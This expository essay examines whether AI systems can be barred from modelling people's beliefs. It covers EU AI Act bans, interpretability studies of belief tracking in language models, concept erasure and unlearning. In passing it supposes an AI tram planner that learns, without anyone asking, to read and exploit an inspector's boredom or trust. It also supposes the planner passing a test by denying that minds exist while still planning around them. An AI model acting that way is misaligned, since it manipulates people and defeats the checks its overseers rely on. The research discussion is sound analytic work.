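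A ban on person-specific accuracy would restrict systems that are good at reading people. The Act's ban is based partly on serious doubts, cited in its preamble, about whether these systems work, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It is also based on the power that employers and schools have over the people they watch. The ban would cover the mistaken assistant if it read emotions from faces in an office, even if its readings were wrong.

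According to the European Commission, observing that someone is smiling isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but an employer may not use a system that infers from a frown or the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy. This distinction is close to the one between behaviour-reading and attributing mental states, and it has the same weakness. If a shop found that 30% of staff who smile fewer than 20 times a shift resign within a year, compared with 10% of the others, a system could report the infrequent smilers to a manager without representing unhappiness.

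The Commission says that calling an emotion an "attitude" does not avoid the ban. That covers relabelled emotions, but the shop's system has no label for any emotion. A court might still decide that the system infers an intention to leave. If not, the manager could get most of the benefit of the forbidden inference without breaking this ban.

Under the EU AI Act, physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. A tram operator may therefore use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep, but not to detect that a ticket clerk is bored. Employers may detect boredom only where a lack of concentration creates a specific danger, as with dangerous machinery, and even then they can't use the data to judge anyone's performance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that a system can mistake expressions of pain or fatigue for emotions, and that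 the Act's guidelines don't separate emotion from mood.

The Commission's examples show how little the ban depends on what happens inside a system.

| What differs | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reading trainee actors' emotions in a role-play that can't affect their marks | Reading students' interest and attention in class |
| Input data | Inferring emotion from what someone writes | Inferring emotion from how someone types |
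| Setting | A call centre tracks its customers' anger | A call centre tracks its employees' anger |

In the call centre, the same software with the same internal variables could be legal when used on customers and illegal when used on employees. The Act distinguishes "identifying" an emotion from "inferring" it. The Commission takes the first to mean matching a face or voice to an emotion programmed in advance, and the second to include methods that a system learns from data. It applies the ban to both, so a developer can't avoid it by choosing a different technique.

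This makes the rule fairly easy to enforce. An official doesn't need to understand the neural network to establish that a camera points at employees and that its software produces a score for anger. Designers who wanted to forbid belief variables would have to understand how the network works internally.

The ban depends on the type of input data, which leaves a large gap because language models work mainly with text. An employer could have a language model read staff messages and report who seems resentful, and this wouldn't be emotion recognition under the Act's definition. Staab and colleagues found that language models can infer a good deal about people from their Reddit comments.

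The tram inspector would be in much the same position. A system that watched her face on a video call to see when she lost interest might break the rule, since she is at work. But the operator isn't her employer, so it lacks the power over her that the ban is meant to address. The rule wouldn't cover a system that worked out from her written comments and past verdicts that she gives up on long annexes, though other rules might, since her file is personal data. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The operator might break that rule by using an AI to trick her into approving an unsafe plan, but probably not if the plan were only mediocre.

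### Predicting crime from a profile

The AI Act also bans predicting the risk that someone will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. According to its preamble, authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

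The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, especially to analyse or predict things such as their work performance, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour or movements. So a tram planner that uses a passenger's ticket record to predict that he will take the 8:05 is profiling him. This harmless forecast falls into the same category as a prediction that he will commit a robbery. The definition doesn't ban either one, and any difference in how the law treats them comes from other rules.

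Profiling doesn't require person-specific accuracy. The Commission gives the example of a group profile that describes typical gangsters, based on earlier cases. Applying it to an individual counts as profiling him, even though this uses only general facts about gangsters and whatever the authorities know about him. A limit on person-specific accuracy would allow this, because the system predicts him no better than it would predict anyone else with the same characteristics. But he could still be put under surveillance because of what other people did.

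The GDPR's definition depends on whose data is used and what the user wants to learn, so it groups the six cases differently from all three definitions. The lookup table, the mistaken assistant and the simulated brain would probably all count as profiling if someone used them with a real man's data to evaluate him or predict something about him. So would the choice model if a company applied it to named travellers. The models of the fluid and of the chess engine's opponent would not, because neither is about a particular person.

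The European Commission distinguishes predictions about places from predictions about people. Police may use AI to predict which districts will have more burglaries. If they then use a district's score to predict whether one of its residents will commit a crime, the system is about a person, and they may not base the prediction on his profile alone. The distinction resembles the one between predicting how many people will be waiting at a tram stop and predicting what one of them will do. The Commission admits that the two kinds of system aren't always easy to tell apart.

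To keep police from getting around the word "solely" by adding a trivial extra fact to every profile, the Commission says that any other elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". For example, it says the ban would normally cover a tax authority that uses dual nationality, place of birth, number of children and other inferred information to pick out likely tax criminals. But the ban covers only crimes, so where dodging a tram fare is an administrative offence, it wouldn't stop the operator from using the same facts to predict who will do it.

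### Amendments in 2026, and what the rules leave out

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but didn't change the bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction. Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but "high-risk", which brings extra duties for the companies involved. The amendments postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027. They didn't delay the requirement to tell people that such a system is analysing them, which comes under separate transparency rules, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

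AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) lists no formal enforcement action over any of the prohibited practices up to April 2026, though a wiki may miss cases. For now, the distinction between detecting a smile and inferring happiness rests mostly on the Commission's own examples.

These laws weren't written to stop an AI from pursuing its own goals, so they leave some cases out. They protect real people, so neither ban covers a simulated passenger who suffers. They also regulate the purposes for which companies and authorities sell or use an AI. An AI tram planner might learn to read boredom in the inspector's voice because that helps to get plans signed, without anyone asking for this or noticing it. A rule about a system's purpose fits this case badly, because the people responsible for the planner bought it to design tram networks.

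A rule in the 2026 amendments would fit better, though it concerns a completely different harm. It bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

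A company that puts a system on the market can break this ban without intending to. This happens if the system's design or abilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes, and the company hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A similar rule for mind-reading would make the seller of a tram planner responsible if the planner could foreseeably learn to exploit inspectors and the seller had done nothing to prevent it. Officials could enforce the rule by testing what the planner does with different inspectors' files. They would have to decide which uses of a prediction count as exploitation, but not whether the planner represents anyone's beliefs.

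## Whether language models keep beliefs in a separable part

Removing the part of an AI that represents beliefs would be the simplest way to enforce a ban on belief attribution, but it would work only if such a part exists and the AI doesn't need it for anything else. An AI that plans tram services might use the same part to work out that a passenger still expects his tram at the old stop and to notice that a printed timetable is out of date. Removing that part would stop the AI from doing either, even though the operator wants it to keep track of timetables.

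Language models are a good place to look for a separate part that handles beliefs. They can often answer questions about false beliefs even though nobody built in a component for this, and researchers can inspect every weight and activation in openly released models.

### Reading, copying and switching off

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that fetch information from earlier words and add it to the model's record of the current one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 in all.

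As in the search for plans inside networks, a probe can show that this activity contains information about a belief, and activation patching can show whether the model uses it. Researchers can patch one head at a time, for example by copying its output from a story in which a passenger saw the notice about his stop into one in which he didn't. If the model becomes more likely to answer with the new stop, that head carries something that affects the answer.

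In ablation, researchers switch off part of a model, often by setting its output to zero, and see which abilities suffer. This is closer to what a ban would do. If a model kept beliefs in a separate part, switching that part off would damage its answers about beliefs and little else.

Patching results can depend heavily on the details of the method. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat such results as evidence that a component contributes under a particular set-up, not as a full explanation of how the model works.

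Early evidence came from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), in which Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained simple probes to read characters' beliefs from a model's activity. Nguyen reports that steering models along the directions these probes found significantly changed how well the models answered questions about false beliefs. Other researchers found that such probes worked better on larger models, though even a model with 70 million parameters accurately represented the situation as an all-knowing observer would see it.

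So the information is in the model, and it can affect the answers. But a signal that meant only "this version is out of date" might pass the same tests, and a model could use that signal for many purposes besides tracking beliefs.

### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for this kind of general signal. They used the fact that a photograph can go out of date just as a belief can. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would look for it. In the matching photograph story, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. Both answers are Elm Avenue. If Alice watches the move, or the photographer arrives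 after it, the answer is Juniper Lane.

A third version used Python code and had no people in it. The instruction `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, so a later change to `a` leaves `b` as it was. `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. The model has to output the value of one item of `b` after `a` changes. A copied list, like Alice's belief, keeps the old value.

The researchers patched every attention head in Qwen2.5-14B, one at a time, between pairs of prompts. In some pairs, only one prompt contained something out of date, but the right answer was the same for both. In others, the right answers differed, but either both prompts contained something out of date or neither did. This let the researchers separate the heads that register a mismatch, mostly in layers 29 to 35, from the heads that retrieve the answer, mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both things changed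 at once, the sum of a head's two separate effects predicted its actual effect, with a correlation of 0.98 across heads.

The mismatch heads were largely the same for all three kinds of prompt. Across the 1,920 heads, effects correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and Python code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. If the model had special machinery for minds, the heads' effects on belief stories would probably not resemble their effects on code more than their effects on stories about photographs.

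Similar patterns of heads could still carry different signals, so Sahin and colleagues tried moving the signals between tasks. They picked 22 heads that mattered for mismatches in belief stories and measured how each head's output differed between prompts with and without a mismatch. They then added this difference to the heads' outputs on other prompts and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the wrong answer. The table gives each shift as a percentage of the shift produced by a signal from the same kind of prompt.

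| Where the signal came from | Questions about beliefs | Questions about photographs | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Signals from photographs shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than signals from other belief stories did. Reversing the signals reversed the effect, and giving each head another head's signal nearly eliminated it. The sharing is only partial, though, since code signals had less than a quarter of the full effect on photographs.

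In all the stories, the text mentioned the out-of-date place first, so heads that merely favoured first-mentioned places would have produced the same results. In the Python prompts, the researchers varied position separately by adding irrelevant lists before or after the code. In one set of programs, the heads' outputs correlated far more strongly with the difference between a copy and a second name (0.85) than with position (at most 0.21). In a more complicated set, position fitted better, so Sahin and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same length and the same answer in the same place. Patching the heads in these pairs still had about 90% to 99% as much effect as in unmatched pairs, so a difference in position can't explain most of the effect.

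They repeated the head-by-head patching on belief and photograph stories in Google's Gemma-2-27B and again found that the important heads overlapped. They did the steering only in Qwen.

These results are discouraging for a designer who wants to remove beliefs from a model, because the most promising target in Qwen is the machinery that distinguishes an old version of something from the current one. A tram planner needs to make that distinction whenever someone updates the track database while an engineer is still working from a copy.

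In one of the study's side experiments, the researchers took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories in the model's activity after layer 41, just before most of the answer heads, and added four times that difference to new prompts. Accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 93% to 64%, while a random change of the same size lowered it only to 86%. On simple questions about where something was, with no belief involved, the average probability the model gave to the right answer also fell, from 0.90 to 0.63. Its answers to unrelated questions about facts, arithmetic and code hardly changed.

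Subtracting the difference, which is closer to removing it, had much less effect. The model still answered 94% of false-belief questions correctly, down from 97%, and a random change lowered accuracy just as much. Subtracting twice as much made the model name the wrong location more often, but about a third of its answers then named neither location. Even with a good idea of where the signal was, the researchers had no way to make the model lose track of false beliefs without causing other errors.

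Sahin and colleagues caution that belief-specific computation may also exist. Finding a general mechanism doesn't rule out others, and the correlation of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs allows for considerable differences. In Qwen, 49 heads had a statistically significant effect in belief stories, compared with 19 in photograph stories, and some of the extra heads might be specific to beliefs. In Gemma, though, the counts were 38 for belief stories and 47 for photograph stories, so the gap in Qwen may mean little.

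The stories were also very simple. They used three basic plots, each with one change and one person's belief about it, and none tested desires, intentions or beliefs about other people's beliefs. The inspector's trust in long safety annexes is unlike an out-of-date photograph, and a model might handle it quite differently.

### The comparison with human brains

Neuroscientists have made the same comparison between beliefs and photographs in people and got a different result. The right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the right side of the brain, responds substantially more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs, maps or signs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have brain mechanisms dedicated to thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues also cite papers in which researchers question this interpretation, including one on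 whether the comparison really tests working memory.

The human region and the mismatch heads in Qwen seem to carry almost opposite information. Activity in the region reflects which situation a person has in mind, but not whether the person is right. The heads reflect whether something is out of date, but their outputs reveal very little about which answer is correct. The region would at least be a plausible place to start designing a ban for human brains. But brain scans show only where activity rises, and a region involved in processing beliefs can also be necessary for other things.

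### Switching off the units that respond to minds

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, someone who says "Great, we'll be early" in a traffic jam means the opposite. They used the neuroscientists' method, but also switched the units off, which scans can't do.

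They began by testing 48 models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of questions about mental states and 16 about pragmatics. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weak evidence on its own, because stronger models do better at most things. But a model's score on the mental-state questions predicted its pragmatics score better than its score on basic language tests did.

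For the ablations, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 20 models stories that call for reasoning about minds and control stories that don't. One set compared stories about false beliefs and desires with stories about outdated photographs and physical cause and effect, and with descriptions of people and animals. Another used the same story twice and changed only the question. In one example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a computer glitch turns her offer into 1 euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The model has to say either what Ben believes about Nora or how much money he will end up with.

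The researchers then zeroed the units (individual numbers in the model's activity) that differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units that differed least. Scores on theory of mind and pragmatics both fell more in the first case, but the extra drop was small. On the scale of their statistical analysis, the theory-of-mind score fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than with the control units.

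The ablations caused no reliable drop in basic language ability, which the researchers measured with tests of grammar and of whether one sentence follows from another. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out a drop, but the result is somewhat encouraging for a ban because it suggests that engineers could remove some social reasoning and keep a model that writes properly. However, the results didn't confirm the prediction that pragmatics would suffer more than basic language. Ablating the units found with the money games produced some of the clearest effects on theory of mind, but it also lowered the basic language scores.

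Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, in which the model reads what each of several boxes contains and then has to say what is in one of them. For most methods of choosing the units, switching them off hurt entity tracking more than any other task, including theory of mind. Reasoning by analogy suffered less consistently.

A unit can respond differently to stories about minds and still be needed for tasks unrelated to minds. An engineer who chose units by their response, as neuroscientists choose brain regions, would have picked some that the tram planner needs for tracking which tram is in which depot.

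### Labels, pointers and who can see whom

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why beliefs and boxes might be linked. It traces how Qwen2.5-14B and two larger models, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B, answer questions about short stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink.

Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each person, container and drink a label that records whether it came first or second. It stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the word "coffee". When someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model uses those two labels to look back through the story and find the label "second drink". It then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps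 a lookback.

A patching experiment in Llama-3-70B confirmed this by copying activity from one story into another. In the first story, the answer was tea, which was also the first drink. In the second, the answer was coffee and the first drink was beer. When the activity came from a late layer, the model answered "tea". When it came from one of the layers between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the right answer to neither story. At that depth, the activity evidently encoded an instruction to get the first drink rather than a particular word.

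Nothing in these steps is specific to minds. A model could use the same labels to track which tram is at which platform, and Prakash and colleagues regard lookbacks as a basic part of how models reason about any text. Removing the labels would stop a model from distinguishing Bob's belief from Carla's, but it would probably also stop it from distinguishing platform 1 from platform 2.

The step most likely to be specific to beliefs occurs when the story specifies who can see whom. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes is in her cup. If he can see her, the model forms another label for this relation and uses it to add what Carla did to its account of what Bob believes. When the researchers patched this information in from a story where he could see her, the model stopped answering "unknown" and named the drink.

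A designer might try to remove only this step. The tram planner could then no longer work out that a passenger knows about the new stop because he watched the workers move the sign. It could still represent beliefs he formed through his own actions, such as where he last caught a tram. It is also unclear whether the step is specific to seeing, because a model may use the same machinery for a security camera that covers one platform and not another, or for a computer that receives updates from a second one. Prakash and colleagues tested only stories about people, and with two characters per story they couldn't determine exactly what information the step retrieves.

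### Claims of a small or local part

*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) at first looks like strong evidence for a part that designers could remove. It found that altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, could damage theory of mind. That is 80,000 parameters in a model with 8 billion. Wu, Guo and colleagues identified the parameters to which theory-of-mind answers were especially sensitive, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining sensitive ones with an average value. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on eight kinds of theory-of-mind question fell from 67% to 43%, while random changes had no such effect.

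But the altered models also became worse at tasks other than theory of mind, such as repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on a broad test of academic knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced this to rotary position embedding, a method many language models use to keep track of word order. The sensitive parameters help to encode how far apart words are, and a model that encodes those distances wrongly will get many things wrong. In Jamba, which doesn't use this method, the researchers found no small set of parameters whose alteration did significant harm.

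The detailed scores are also odd. One version of Llama-3-8B improved from 88% to 96% on false-belief questions about someone who reads a misleading label on a bag and doesn't look inside. Its score fell from 41% to 17% when the person had opened the container and knew what was in it. A model that had lost the ability to represent mistaken beliefs should have shown the opposite pattern. Wu and colleagues also tried many settings for each model and reported whichever did the most harm, which makes the effects look larger. This matters for a ban because an ability can depend on a tiny set of parameters that aren't specific to it.

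Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, make the most direct case that language models keep beliefs in a local part. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on conversations in which people negotiate over food, water and firewood or try to persuade each other. They inserted a model's activity from one layer into a second copy of the model and asked that copy what the speakers believed, wanted or intended. The answers were generally best when the activity came from early layers. For one negotiator's desires, Llama-3's accuracy was 41% with activity from layer 2 and 2% with layer 24.

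Li and colleagues then trained only the early layers to make these mental states easier to read. Human judges' average rating of Llama-3's theory-of-mind reasoning in negotiations rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training many more layers raised it only to 0.31. The researchers take this as evidence that social reasoning is localised.

The early layers are a surprising place for reasoning about minds, since the mismatch heads in Qwen2.5-14B were well past the middle of the network. One possible explanation is that activity in the early layers is still close to the original words, so the second copy of the model could recover the conversation from it and infer the desires itself. If so, the method found where the conversation is easiest to recover rather than where the model reasons about minds. The training result doesn't settle this, because improving an ability by adjusting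 certain layers doesn't show that the ability is located there. Switching off a model's early layers would also remove most of its ability to process text.

### Saying that something has a mind

One kind of mind-modelling seems separable from the rest, though it is not the kind that matters for this ban. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) examines how readily models say that they have minds, or that robots, animals and oceans do. Developers often train models not to claim consciousness, and the paper tests whether this training also weakens the models' ability to reason about what people think.

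Researchers counteracted the effect of safety training in three small models. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' ratings of how far chatbots have minds rose by 2.3 points, and their ratings of their own consciousness rose by 2.1. Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests didn't change significantly, although a drop of about 4 percentage points on one test was close to the usual threshold for significance. Inside Llama-3-8B, ordinary training had made the direction for attributing minds to things point away from the direction for safety, but had hardly changed the relation between safety and theory of mind.

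Developers can therefore teach a model to deny that things have minds without making it noticeably worse at predicting what people believe. That is useful for a company that doesn't want its chatbot to claim feelings. For the ban, it mostly means that testing what a model says about minds may not show whether it models them. The tram planner could pass such a test by declining to describe the inspector as having thoughts, and still write the plan around what she is likely to conclude from it.

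### The experiment that would decide it

Nobody has yet measured what the model loses when the heads that Sahin and colleagues found are switched off. Their patching shows that these heads affect answers about beliefs, photographs and code, but not whether the model could still answer correctly without them. Tsvilodub and colleagues did ablate units, but they chose them by a coarser method and didn't test the models on photographs or code afterwards.

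A decisive experiment would combine the two. Researchers would use patching on one set of stories to find the heads that matter for belief questions. They would divide these heads into those that also matter for photographs or code and those that don't, then switch off each group separately. They would test the model on new questions about beliefs, photographs, code and boxes, and on practical work such as planning a tram route from a timetable that has changed. For comparison, they would switch off the same number of other heads in the same layers.

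| What suffers | What it would mean for a ban |
|---|---|
| Belief questions, and little else | The model has a separate part for beliefs, and designers could remove it cheaply |
| Beliefs, photographs, code and boxes together | Removing beliefs would cost the model its grasp of old and current versions of things |
| Nothing much | Other parts can do the same work, and designers haven't yet found everything they would have to remove |

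The choice of belief questions would matter a great deal. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which studies the newer models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, separates questions that a model can answer by a shortcut from questions that it can't. For example, if the right answer is also where the object really is, a model that had lost all ability to represent beliefs could still do well. The test should also include desires and longer stories in which people come and go and tell each other things. Sahin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which accuracy on deliberately difficult stories of this kind fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Researchers would need a stronger model than these, since they can't measure the loss of an ability that a model never had.

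On the evidence so far, disabling the heads a model uses to track beliefs would most likely also impair its handling of photographs and code, at least in simple stories. That evidence comes from models that are small and old by current standards, and larger ones might have developed more specialised parts, as people apparently have. Even if researchers found heads that a model needed only for tracking beliefs, they would have to repeat the test after any further training, in case the model had regained the ability.

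## Whether a forbidden model returns in another form

A model of people may come back after designers remove it, without anyone intending it, because the AI still has to predict everything that people affect. Yudkowsky raised this problem for every "epistemic exclusion", his name for a restriction on what an AI may model. Suppose an AI must be very good at predicting everything except what is inside your basement. The electricity meter, the damp in the kitchen floor and the plumber's next visit may all depend on the basement. He thought many simple ways of imposing the exclusion would lead the AI to build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but plays the same role.

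His other example is an excellent mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. Any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 is divisible by 3, and the digits of 333 add up to 9, so the mathematician would have to ignore this rule whenever 333 came up. The mathematician would also have trouble multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the calculation shows that 333 is 3 × 111.

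The tram planner could have the same problem. Suppose its designers forbid it to model the inspector but want it to order rails in time for construction, which starts once she signs. In past projects, construction started sooner when the plan had a long safety annex. The planner could learn a quantity that looks like administrative delay and shrinks as annexes get longer. That quantity would contain much of what her file reveals about her.

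### Recovering something nobody observes

A small calculation shows why training favours such substitutes. Suppose someone is home half the time. When someone is home, the lights are on with probability 0.9 and water is running with probability 0.8. When the house is empty, each probability is 0.1. The lights and the water are otherwise unrelated. A predictor receives only these two signals, and its designers have prevented it from using any variable that represents "someone is home".

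The lights are on 50% of the time and the water runs 45% of the time. If the two were independent, both would happen together with probability 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The true figure is

P(both) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.365

| What the predictor sees | True probability | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on, water running | 0.365 | 0.225 |
| Lights on, water off | 0.135 | 0.275 |
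| Lights off, water running | 0.085 | 0.225 |
| Lights off, water off | 0.415 | 0.275 |

A predictor that treats the signals as independent loses, on average,

Σ true × log₂(true / independent) ≈ 0.24 bits per observation

The mutual information between the lights and the water is about 0.243 bits per observation. Over 1,000 observations, a model that includes the connection makes the data about 2²⁴³ times more probable than a model without it, so training for accuracy strongly rewards anything that supplies the connection.

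The simplest stand-in is a rule that water runs with probability 0.73 when the lights are on and 0.17 when they are off. With only these two signals, the rule predicts the water from the lights as well as a variable for occupancy could. With more signals, the variable greatly reduces how many numbers the predictor needs. A full table of probabilities for ten on-off signals needs 1,023 numbers, but 21 are enough if occupancy explains all the connections between the signals. Three signals are generally enough to work out how often someone is home and how each signal depends on it, because they give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. The predictor can do this without observing the person, and its variable for occupancy would be unlabelled.

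Designers can't block every stand-in for the forbidden model and keep the forecast. The lights and the water are connected only through whoever is at home, so a system whose internal state holds no information about the occupants can't use the lights to predict the water.

Language models can also recover a variable that their training text never names. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. The model had presumably learned a lot about Paris beforehand, so it only had to match the distances to a place it already knew. A system that had never learned anything about people would have a harder task.

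### What people leave behind

People also arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so an AI can learn what they want without watching anyone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to cross a room to a purple door. Its owner, Alice, forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. But the vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so the robot can infer that she doesn't want it broken.

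Their algorithm considers what Alice might care about and simulates how she would have acted from some earlier moment. It then chooses the preferences that make the present state of the room most probable:

θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

Here θ stands for Alice's preferences and s₀ for the room as the robot finds it. The probability adds up all the ways she could have brought the room to that state. Suppose someone indifferent to vases would break this one on half their walks across the room, while someone who cared would break it on one walk in twenty. One walk that leaves it intact multiplies the odds that Alice cares by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Ten such walks multiply them by about 600.

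The robot went around the vase. In another simulated environment it had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket near some trees and started picking apples. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot broke it, because an intact vase was then no evidence about her wishes. Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm the rules of each environment and a hand-made list of what might matter, such as the number of broken vases. They call these assumptions unrealistic, since a real robot would have to work out for itself which features of a room were the result of what people had done. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) suggests that agents trained by reinforcement learning learn something about the preferences of people around them even without a special algorithm.

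Even if every passenger record were deleted, the tram planner could still learn about people from the city itself. A path worn across the grass shows where people want to go, and a shelter that the operator has moved twice suggests that somebody complained.

### Erasing a concept from a network's activity

Engineers who try to remove something from a trained network may remove only an output, so that the network stops giving an answer it could still produce. They may remove information, so that nobody can recover the answer from the network. Or they may remove an ability, so that the network can't work out the answer even when given the evidence.

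A network can stop reporting a feature while still holding information about it. In *Hidden not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied tiny networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They made features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis, so that erasing the axis would damage both, and trained the networks to stop reporting B. They then measured how often a network's output for B was higher on an input that contained B than on one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. The average score fell to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias on that output, raised it to 0.815, so the training had mostly hidden B. When the training could also change the part of the network that compresses the features, restoring the bias had no effect. A simple probe's score also fell from 0.867 to 0.511, although more flexible predictors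 could still find traces of B.

Concept erasure tries to remove the information directly, by editing a network's internal activity until probes can't read a chosen concept from it. The edit has to block more than linear probes. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested 13 language models on three concepts, one of which was the gender of the person a biography describes. After a standard method that guards only against linear probes, a small neural network could still read the concepts 18 to 19 percentage points better than guessing. The paper's best method repeatedly trains a probe and edits the activity to defeat it, while keeping the activity close to patterns that ordinary text produces. In 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, this reduced the average advantage over guessing to about zero while lowering accuracy on a second concept, which the researchers wanted to keep,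 by no more than three points. In the other two, accuracy on the second concept fell by more than three points.

Erasing one concept while keeping the other was harder when the two were correlated, as gender and profession are. When Avitan and colleagues allowed a loss of only one point in predicting profession, they erased gender completely in 3 of the 13 models. When they allowed a loss of five points, they erased it completely in 12.

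Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, show where such losses come from. Their method trains one network to produce an edited version of the activity, and a second to rebuild the original from that version plus the erased concept. The training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the edited activity and the concept

so that the edited version keeps everything except the concept. With activity from the language model BERT, a probe could identify gender only about 56% of the time, roughly chance, while another still identified the profession, out of 28, about 74% of the time. The best earlier method managed about 61% for profession at the same level of erasure.

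They also simulated items described by three numbers and varied how strongly the concept depended on the first. The erasure always succeeded, and the other two numbers survived almost perfectly. But the more the concept depended on the first number, the more of that number the method had to destroy. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) makes the converse point that keeping what a correlated task needs may mean keeping some ability to predict the concept.

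Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that erasure did less damage in more capable models, which separate concepts better. Whether that would help with beliefs is uncertain, because the only language model in which researchers have closely compared mistaken beliefs with out-of-date photographs handles both with much the same components.

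In these experiments, the researchers edited the activity at one point in the model so that their probes could no longer detect certain information there. The model could still compute that information because its weights hadn't changed. Its earlier layers will compute a person's gender again from the next biography, so the operator has to apply the edit every time. The method also needs labelled examples. Gender is easy to label in a biography, but few engineers could label a thousand inspectors' comments with what each inspector believed.

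### Unlearning facts about people

Unlearning changes a model's weights. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named *Carrie* as Stephen King's first novel. After unlearning, it answered *The Sun Also Rises*, which is by Ernest Hemingway. The model may still contain the right answer even though it gave a wrong one.

Unlearning can suppress a model's direct answers about a person but leave most of the connections between facts in place, which other kinds of questions can reveal. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people, each with 24 pictures and a set of personal details, and taught them to models that handle both images and text. They then used several unlearning methods to make the models forget five of the 60. In the most telling case, changing the language-related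 part of Qwen3-VL-4B cut correct answers to direct questions about the five from 99% to 45%, while the figure for the other 55 fell only from 100% to 94%. But the model could still combine clues to reconstruct facts about the forgotten people's identities and relationships 76% of the time, compared with 71% before unlearning and 24% for a model that had never learned about them.

Another method lowered the model's results for the five to about the level of an untaught model, but it did the same for the 55 people it was supposed to leave alone. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), several models could still identify a forgotten author after unlearning, from a list of attributes that didn't include the name.

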